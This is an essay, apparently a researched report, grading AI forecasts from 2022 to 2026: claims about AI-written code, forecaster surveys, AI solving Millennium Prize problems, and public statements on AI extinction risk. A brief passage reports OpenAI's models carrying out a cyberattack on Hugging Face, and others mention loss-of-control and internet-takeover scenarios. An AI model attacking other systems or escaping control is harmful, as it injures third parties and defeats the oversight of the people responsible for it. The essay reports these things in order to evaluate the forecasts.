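Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the most disputed of these forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that within a year it might be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. He was answering a question about jobs, so most listeners would have taken him to mean software in general.

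On that reading he was wrong. In April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI had written perhaps 20–30% of the code in some of the company's projects, and Google put the figure at well over 30% for its new code. Both companies build AI, and nobody has shown that AI was writing close to 90% of the code at the world's banks, hospitals and governments five months later.

Amodei defended the forecast in October 2025, saying it was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Anthropic later told investors that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, a year after the deadline, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). That figure doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. It also covers only one firm, whose engineers know the tool especially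 well and have a strong incentive to use it.

AI's share of code can also rise without people writing any less. According to the same filing, the amount of code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500, of which Claude writes 92%. The engineer would still be writing 360 lines, more than three times as many as before. In practice, Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of typing it. But the example shows why writing 90% of the code is not the same as doing 90% of the job, and Taylor also rejected the number of lines as a relevant measure. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger noted an Ars Technica report that coding agents were producing more code but not more finished software.

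Zuckerberg made a narrower forecast and did better. In April 2025 he guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI work, not counting autocomplete. Only Meta can measure that share, but Anthropic's was above 90% by September 2026, so a share above half at Meta is very plausible. His January 2025 forecast that AI would probably be able to work as a "midlevel engineer" that year is much harder to score, because a model can write code as well as such an engineer without being able to do the rest of the job.

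The insiders made errors in both directions. Musk and Amodei, who gain when customers and investors expect rapid progress, gave dates that were too early. Gates also had a stake, but his date was too late.

### Public scorecards

A few people now grade AI forecasts in public. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracks, and only one had come true. The four failures were Musk's forecast for 2025, Amodei's on code, Altman's on agents, and one on radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found only one fully correct, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic. Marcus had predicted that no AI system would complete more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of the year.

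These samples are too small to give a reliable success rate. With one success in five, the true rate for forecasts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%, and with one in twelve it could be as high as 38%. Musk and Amodei also appear on both lists.

How the website chooses and words its forecasts matters at least as much. It logs what it calls the "loudest" public predictions, and a bold claim with a short deadline is more likely to fail than a modest one. It also sometimes grades a different claim from the one the speaker made. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them. The site marked this wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether software could read scans better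 than a doctor. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, which could not turn out to be wrong.

For its one success, the site credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In an exchange with another researcher, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky had put the probability at "at least 16%" and Christiano had put it at 8%. At 16%, Yudkowsky's Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.71, compared with 0.85 for Christiano and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Yudkowsky was more accurate than Christiano, but he had not said that an AI would probably win gold.

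Nine of the ten predictions that Taylor marked as false or mostly false overestimated AI progress. The exception was her own, which underestimated how quickly language models would learn to solve a word puzzle. She warned of a selection effect, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect rapid progress.

Deadlines add a second bias, because annual lists catch optimists' mistakes sooner than pessimists'. A forecast that something will happen by 2025 fails when that year ends, but a forecast that it is decades away can't fail until it happens. A forecast with no date, like Chomsky's, may never appear on a scorecard. Taylor's list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in 2025. That forecast was wrong, with a Brier score of 0.36. The mathematician working with Claude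 posted the proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than eleven months after the deadline.

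## How AI researchers and forecasters did on AI progress

Researchers who ask large groups for probabilities have lately found that AI specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. Lists of bold quotations about AI, by contrast, mostly record people who expected too much too soon.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 domain experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the questions now have known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI achieved on four tests.

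| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts gave about two and a half times as much probability to the real outcomes as the superforecasters did, but they too were surprised. On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.95 and the experts' 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Outside the tournament, few mathematicians had expected AI to do so well so soon, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Rapid improvement in language models explains all four results, so as evidence they are closer to one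 surprise than four.

The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and green technology, but this made them more accurate only on AI.

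Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about 97th in a group of 100.

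Individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage, since many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median was probably a little more accurate than assuming no change, but it did not beat assuming that the trend would continue.

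The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

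### Famous open problems in mathematics

Several groups have forecast when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, which it did in 2026. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents directed by its mathematicians had solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The agents showed that a solution can sometimes "blow up", or break down at some point. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the announcement a milestone and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had worked together.

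OpenAI released hundreds more results in October. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of them, but he was sure that mathematicians who understood the 372 papers could do new things with the ideas.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, followed in November after months of work with Claude. A computer had checked the proof, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

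In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) collected what several groups had expected of AI progress. Todd writes about AI and sits on one of the forecasting panels he discusses, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. The table adds three forecasts from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which reports the forecasts of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

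| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Against the result of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers (domain experts) | December 2024 | Median date about 2054 | 28 years too late |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (interested insider) | January 2025 | Close to solving one problem, within "a year or year and a half" | Two months too early, and OpenAI got there first |
| President of the Clay Mathematics Institute | June 2025 | AI is "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems | Wrong within 15 months |
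| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google (interested insider) | July 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians within about a year | About right |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | Replying to Schmidt | "Pure fantasy" | Wrong |
| LEAP's median expert | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Much too low |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by December 2027 | Much too low |

If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2054, the researchers' median, would imply about a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, much the same as Todd's figure and LEAP's. LEAP's superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers to its experts, so neither technical knowledge nor a good forecasting record helped the typical forecaster on this question.

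LEAP's medians were also close to a simple baseline. One solution in 25 years is a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution after September 2025 was about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The median expert's forecasts for 2027 and 2030 were therefore about what one would expect if AI helped with every solution but did not speed any of them up.

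In their written reasons, panellists who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one problem had been solved since 2000. They also argued that Olympiad questions have known solutions, while an open problem needs new concepts that language models could not produce. Those who gave high probabilities thought progress on increasingly hard test questions would carry over to unsolved problems, partly because a computer can check a proof. Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and producing new insight, but the gap turned out to be small.

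Some of the low forecasts reflected the Clay institute's rules rather than doubts about AI. The institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so several panellists thought a "yes" by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible whatever AI achieved. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more by 2030, which the median does not show.

The two insiders did better than the panels. Hassabis had direct knowledge, since DeepMind was working on Navier–Stokes with a team of mathematicians. LEAP's more confident forecasters treated his statement as strong evidence, while the doubters mostly left it out or dismissed it as corporate talk. His stake in the outcome was a good reason for caution, but ignoring him made their forecasts worse. Schmidt's success is harder to interpret, because one correct bold forecast is only weak evidence of good judgement in general.

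Marcus's record is mixed. He made the only fully correct forecast on Jessica Taylor's list for 2025, then misjudged mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it without extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. That is a fair account of how Alpöge and Claude worked, but it doesn't justify "pure fantasy", since Schmidt's critics in 2025 were not predicting that a mathematician and an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis together the following year.

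Marcus made a better point about the October release in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026). He complained that OpenAI had not explained its procedure or said how often the model failed, so nobody could tell whether the ability would extend beyond mathematics. A forecaster who was right about proofs, which a computer can check, may still be wrong about work that is harder to verify.

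### The LEAP panel's other misses

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Most of their forecasts run to 2030 or 2040, but AI has already surpassed several of them.

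| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, problems that might take a maths PhD student days | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled-human hours | Experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026, before the survey had closed |
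| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The public was further off on FrontierMath, with a median forecast of 50% by 2030. The LiveCodeBench result is less impressive than it looks, because the set had only 15 problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the median expert as "substantially underestimating" progress.

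Superforecasters usually expected slightly less progress than experts, but they changed their minds more. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-point scale. Among people who answered both times, the average rating rose by 0.39 points for superforecasters, 0.20 for experts and 0.07 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By then, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

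The panel's largest disagreement with AI company leaders is still unsettled. Murphy and colleagues note that the leaders predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The average expert gave a 23% chance that the panel would describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030, and a 28% chance that it would say progress had stalled near 2025 levels. The estimate for a stall looks too high given the results in mathematics.

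A forecaster can find a question easy and still get it wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interviewer asked the forecaster whether the Millennium Prize question had been harder than the others. He said it hadn't felt harder, but that only the outcome could show whether it was.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

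People who expected rapid progress have been more accurate about what AI can do. Around the start of 2025, 421 readers of the website AI Digest forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

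| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
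| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The readers were nearly exact on two tests and too optimistic on only one. They underestimated revenue by almost half because many assumed it would double or triple, as it had before. It grew almost fivefold. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, which it did.

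These readers had chosen to follow AI closely, so they are not a fair sample of specialists. But their general outlook doesn't explain their accuracy, because those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the test results no better than those who expected them later. Following recent results probably mattered more, since the largest error on a test, Cybench, arose partly because some people had not extended the existing trend.

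In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a more extreme forecast, *AI 2027*. The scenario described, month by month, how AI might automate programming and then become superintelligent during 2027. Two of its writers later graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each measure was moving with the pace in the scenario (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). They found that, overall, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months away would take about 18 months.

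The scenario's detailed predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 66% of the pace in the scenario's published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace its model should have shown.

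The writers judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule, including one that general-purpose AI assistants would struggle to find many users in 2025. Forecasters may grade their own descriptive predictions generously, but numerical predictions are easier to check. In July 2026 the two raised their estimate of the pace of progress to about 75% of the forecast pace.

Todd's October 2026 comparison covered all these groups over 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts. That is compatible with a pace of 65–75%, because most other forecasters missed by much more. LEAP's median expert forecast that AI would reach 75% on FrontierMath by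 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd also graded himself and found that three of his five formal LEAP forecasts fell within the ranges he had given, while the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output.

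Todd suggests that reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. This rule would give Dario Amodei's forecast about code until September 2026. By then the forecast had come true for Anthropic's own code, but no one has shown that it had for software in general. Elon Musk's forecast of a million robotaxis fails even under this rule, since Tesla still had none on the road after three times the forecast period. The rule seems to work better for forecasts of what a laboratory's models will do than for forecasts of what the rest of the world will do with them.

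Todd chose a period of unusually fast progress, which favored anyone inclined to expect a lot. His comparison is also uneven, because company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews while the other groups gave numerical answers to set questions.

### Older surveys

The specialists looked better over earlier periods. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk article published after ChatGPT appeared, judged that the researchers' overall picture had been "just right".

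Researchers then moved their longer forecasts to earlier dates. In a 2022 survey, their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060. A year later it was 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the date for full automation of all jobs had moved from 2164 to 2116. The dates for tasks and jobs differ by decades, even though a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Changing only the wording of a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so a median such as 2054 for a famous mathematics problem may partly reflect how the survey worded the question.

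In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that the comparison between the two groups rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. People often cite the comparison as evidence that expertise doesn't help with predicting AI timelines. Even a sound comparison would have shown only that the two groups gave similar dates, since nobody yet knew which dates were right.

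### Why the tallies disagree

Most of the failed forecasts on the AI Forecast Ledger and on Taylor's list overestimated AI progress, while Todd and the Forecasting Research Institute found mostly underestimates. Both findings can be correct because the ledger and Taylor's list collect forecasts that attracted attention, and Todd and the Institute use the middle forecast of a group.

Suppose 100 people forecast when AI will reach some milestone. Their median answer is 2032, but three say 2025, and journalists quote those three. If the milestone arrives in 2027, a scorecard based on quotations will show forecasts that were two years too early, while a survey of all 100 people will show a median that was five years too late.

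The subject of the forecast also matters. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters on the website Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI tests and overestimated other measures, such as computing power and the number of research papers. Many of the quoted predictions that failed were about workplaces and roads, where a new ability takes time to spread, while most of the survey questions resolved so far were about tests. Revenue is an important exception because it measures real use, yet even AI Digest's optimistic readers expected only about half of what the companies earned.

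Narrow ranges make both kinds of error worse. Late in 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and for each one they gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of his readers could be right under any outcome, even though they were free to answer "between 0% and 100%" (Carlini 2025). Readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and readers who thought it was a fad were both overconfident.

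## What public figures say about catastrophic AI risk

Test results have shown that many forecasts of how fast AI would improve were wrong, but nothing has yet tested forecasts about whether AI will kill a large share of humanity. Many prominent people have spoken about that danger since 2023, but very few have given a probability, a date or an account of how it would happen.

### Two open statements and a poll of chief executives

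On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Most of the best-known signatories were AI researchers or heads of AI companies. The *Statement on AI Risk* sorts signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", but the second group includes people with a stake in the field, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI. Signatories from outside the field included Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the environmental writer Bill McKibben and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

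People who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign that sentence. In the press release, the group's director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that governments should set up institutions early, because pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". He mentioned malicious use, misinformation and "disempowerment", but did not explain how any of them would lead to extinction.

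Two weeks later, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute polled 119 company heads, including those of Walmart and Coca-Cola. CNN reported that 8% thought AI could destroy humanity within five years and another 34% within ten, while 58% said it could never happen. The combined 42% is the share who thought it possible, not the probability they assigned to it, since an executive who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance can honestly answer "could". Separately, 58% said that people were not overstating the potential catastrophe. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% believed both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated, perhaps because they had smaller disasters in mind.

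The second statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, came out on 22 October 2025. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 71,000 people have signed. The list crosses political lines, as O'Brien (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. It includes Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

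### Which statements anyone could score

The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* collects dated quotations and places each speaker on a scale from "very unlikely" to "almost certain". The editors marked only four of its 22 entries as clear statements of likelihood. One is a survey of AI researchers, and two come from people who work on AI. The only outsider is Lina Khan, a lawyer who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. The editors guessed where most of the other entries belonged on the scale. They placed Altman under "very unlikely" based only on his signature on the extinction statement, which is not evidence of how likely he thought extinction was.

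The table marks what each statement contains. Dario Amodei is an interested insider and is there for comparison.

| Who and when | What they said | Probability | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories, May 2023 | Reducing extinction risk should be "a global priority" | No | No | No |
| Chief executives, June 2023 | 42% thought AI could destroy humanity | No | 5 or 10 years | No |
| Margrethe Vestager, EU competition commissioner, June 2023 | "The likelihood is quite small" | In words only | No | No |
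| Gates, July 2023 | The risks are "real but manageable" | No | No | Only for lesser harms |
| Khan, November 2023 | "Maybe, like, 15%" | Yes | No | No |
| Signatories, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | No | No | Loss of control, without detail |
| Trump, 14 September 2026 | AI destroying humanity is "a HOAX" | Implies almost none | No | No |
| Trump, 8 November 2026 | The risks are manageable | No | No | No |
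| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet | No, only "could" | 6–12 months | Yes |

Khan is the only prominent non-specialist who gave a number, and she said she was hedging toward lower risk because she had to "stay an optimist". Amodei's claim is the most specific, but it concerns damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, not extinction. It is also hard to score, because if nobody has taken over the internet by September 2027, he can still say that a swarm could have done so.

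### Reasons for worry

Some of the worried signatories were relying on specialists. Mark Beall, who signed the 2025 statement, argued that prudence requires listening when AI researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the 2023 statement aloud to the European Parliament that September as the view of "leading AI developers, academics and experts". Relying on specialists is a reasonable way for a politician to form an opinion, but it adds no independent evidence, just as the senators' warnings about Y2K added little to those of the software specialists.

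Other public figures gave their own arguments, which *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collected. The actor Stephen Fry argued that superintelligence would by definition be a power "that we could neither understand nor control". That doesn't follow from the definition, since people control chess programs that easily beat them, but nobody has shown how to control a machine that is better than people at nearly everything. Prince Harry wrote that "there is no second chance". If he is right that the harm would be permanent, even a small probability of it deserves attention, though permanence doesn't make it more likely. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligence unnecessary because narrower tools could cure diseases without the danger.

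The signatories had different concerns. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that imitates humans, grooms children and sells advertising, so counting his signature as a forecast of catastrophe would misrepresent him.

### Reasons for dismissing the danger

Vestager accepted that a risk of extinction "may exist" but called it "quite small". She thought discrimination was a greater danger, because AI systems might not see people "as who they are". Her view fits most specialists' estimates, since "quite small" could mean 0.4% or 5%. She was disputing what regulators should do first.

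The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, wrote in June 2023 that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone "because it's not alive". But a program can do harm without being alive or wanting anything. In July 2026, OpenAI's models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). The attack was far less serious than extinction, but it counts against the idea that software without a will can't be dangerous.

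On 14 September 2026 Trump gave several reasons for calling the danger from AI a hoax. He said the people who warned about AI had also warned about climate change, which he rejects. But the world has warmed, as John von Neumann suggested in 1955 that it might, so the comparison weakens his case. He also said that limits on AI would please only China, which is a reason to fear regulation but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. He added that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", thereby conceding that AI needs some guardrail.

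Trump's best argument was about motive. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. By Ralph Nader's rule, a warning against the speaker's own interests deserves extra weight, so Amodei's call for slower development should count for more than a boast about his products would. Trump concluded instead that something must be wrong with the warning. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts made a similar argument, suggesting that the alarm was a coordinated campaign linked to the election season and to competition from open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. Strict rules could protect large laboratories from such rivals, but that is no reason to doubt the many signatories who have no company to protect.

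### Who changed position

Trump's language changed several times in ten weeks. His administration had opposed AI regulation from the start. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 Vance was also saying that AI had "some downsides".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
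|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's models attack Hugging Face |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for slower development |
| 13 September | Trump warns against slowing down but does not oppose some guardrails |
| 14 September | Trump calls the danger a hoax |
| Late September | Trump hosts AI executives and says they have signed a voluntary accord |
| 4 October | Trump announces an AI task force |
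| 3 November | Republicans lose the House and Senate |
| 8 November | Trump tells CBS "I don't mind guardrails" |
| 19 November | Trump warns against "robust" regulation |

The November interview came five days after what CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) called "an extraordinary midterm repudiation". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards, as long as regulation did not leave the United States far behind China. The defeat may have prompted his softer tone, but the timing doesn't prove it. Duster's *Trump warns against slowing down AI* (2026) reported that he had sounded much the same on 13 September, so the interview may have been a return to his earlier position.

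Trump's policy changed less than his rhetoric. The accord left the companies to police themselves (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*, 2026). Soon after the CBS interview, he again warned that robust rules would "stifle" the industry, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

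Sacks also changed his emphasis. In November 2023 he found "something unsettling" in OpenAI's declared mission of creating AGI, or AI that can match people in every area. After joining the administration, he blamed the alarm about AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". His earlier remark was not a forecast of catastrophe, so this is a smaller reversal than it looks.

Gates has been steadier, and his statements are compatible with one another. In January 2015 he wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence", and he expected the problem to arrive some decades after machines had taken over many jobs. In March 2023 he thought the latest advances had not made it more urgent. He signed the extinction statement that May and called the risks manageable in July.

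Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, also signed the extinction statement, but within months he called talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from problems such as privacy and bias.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 33% to 20–25% after reading the results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. He admitted, however, that the results could justify no more than 5–10%.

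### The tournament's estimates

Tournament participants estimated the risk of two kinds of disaster by 2100. A "catastrophe" would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table lists the tournament's median estimates alongside estimates from other sources.

| Forecasters | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
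| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2% |
| Metaculus users, 2022 and 2023 | Catastrophe caused by AI | 6%, then 15% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, late 2023 | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
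| Khan, 2023 | Extinction caused by AI | 15% |
| Amodei, 2023 | Something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | 10–25% |

These figures don't all describe the same event, so some of the spread comes from wording. AI Impacts tested the effect of wording in its survey of AI researchers by asking different people different questions. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of the AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Even AI researchers evidently don't have settled estimates, so a politician asked on a podcast is unlikely to have one.

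Still, differences in wording cannot explain the eightfold gap between the tournament's two groups, because they answered the same question. Doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only part of it. When the organisers asked the superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction rose to 1%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. This assumption would have reduced the gap to about threefold, and the rest reflects disagreement about what would happen after AGI arrived.

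### Why four months of debate moved neither side

Because nobody could be paid for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid participants for persuasive arguments, for accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and for guessing what other participants would say. Experts and superforecasters argued for four months, but neither group materially changed the other's views.

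Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that this would be puzzling if people weighed evidence impartially, but makes more sense if they look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no upcoming result could embarrass them. Their data fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. These findings cover only the worried participants, though sceptics faced the same lack of feedback.

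Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, described the debate in an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length. It covered 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15, so nobody spent long on the most important points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. None of the experts he met had substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters thought recent progress was the same hype that had preceded earlier disappointments, and some recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than its promoters expected. One doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to published work on the subject and made some headway, but suspected that the man had other doubts he never mentioned.

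The sceptics' comparison of AI with the internet was a sensible starting point, since promoters of new technologies often exaggerate. In 2022, McCluskey had little evidence to show them that AI was different. Better evidence soon appeared, but when the organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most had not changed their minds.

Even the outcome would do little to settle the argument. Suppose someone in 2022 thought the 3% and 0.38% estimates equally likely to be right, and humanity survives AI until 2100. Survival has a 97% chance under the first estimate and a 99.62% chance under the second, so that person should favour the second by only about 51 to 49. A catastrophe would shift their view much more.

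### Track records and risk estimates

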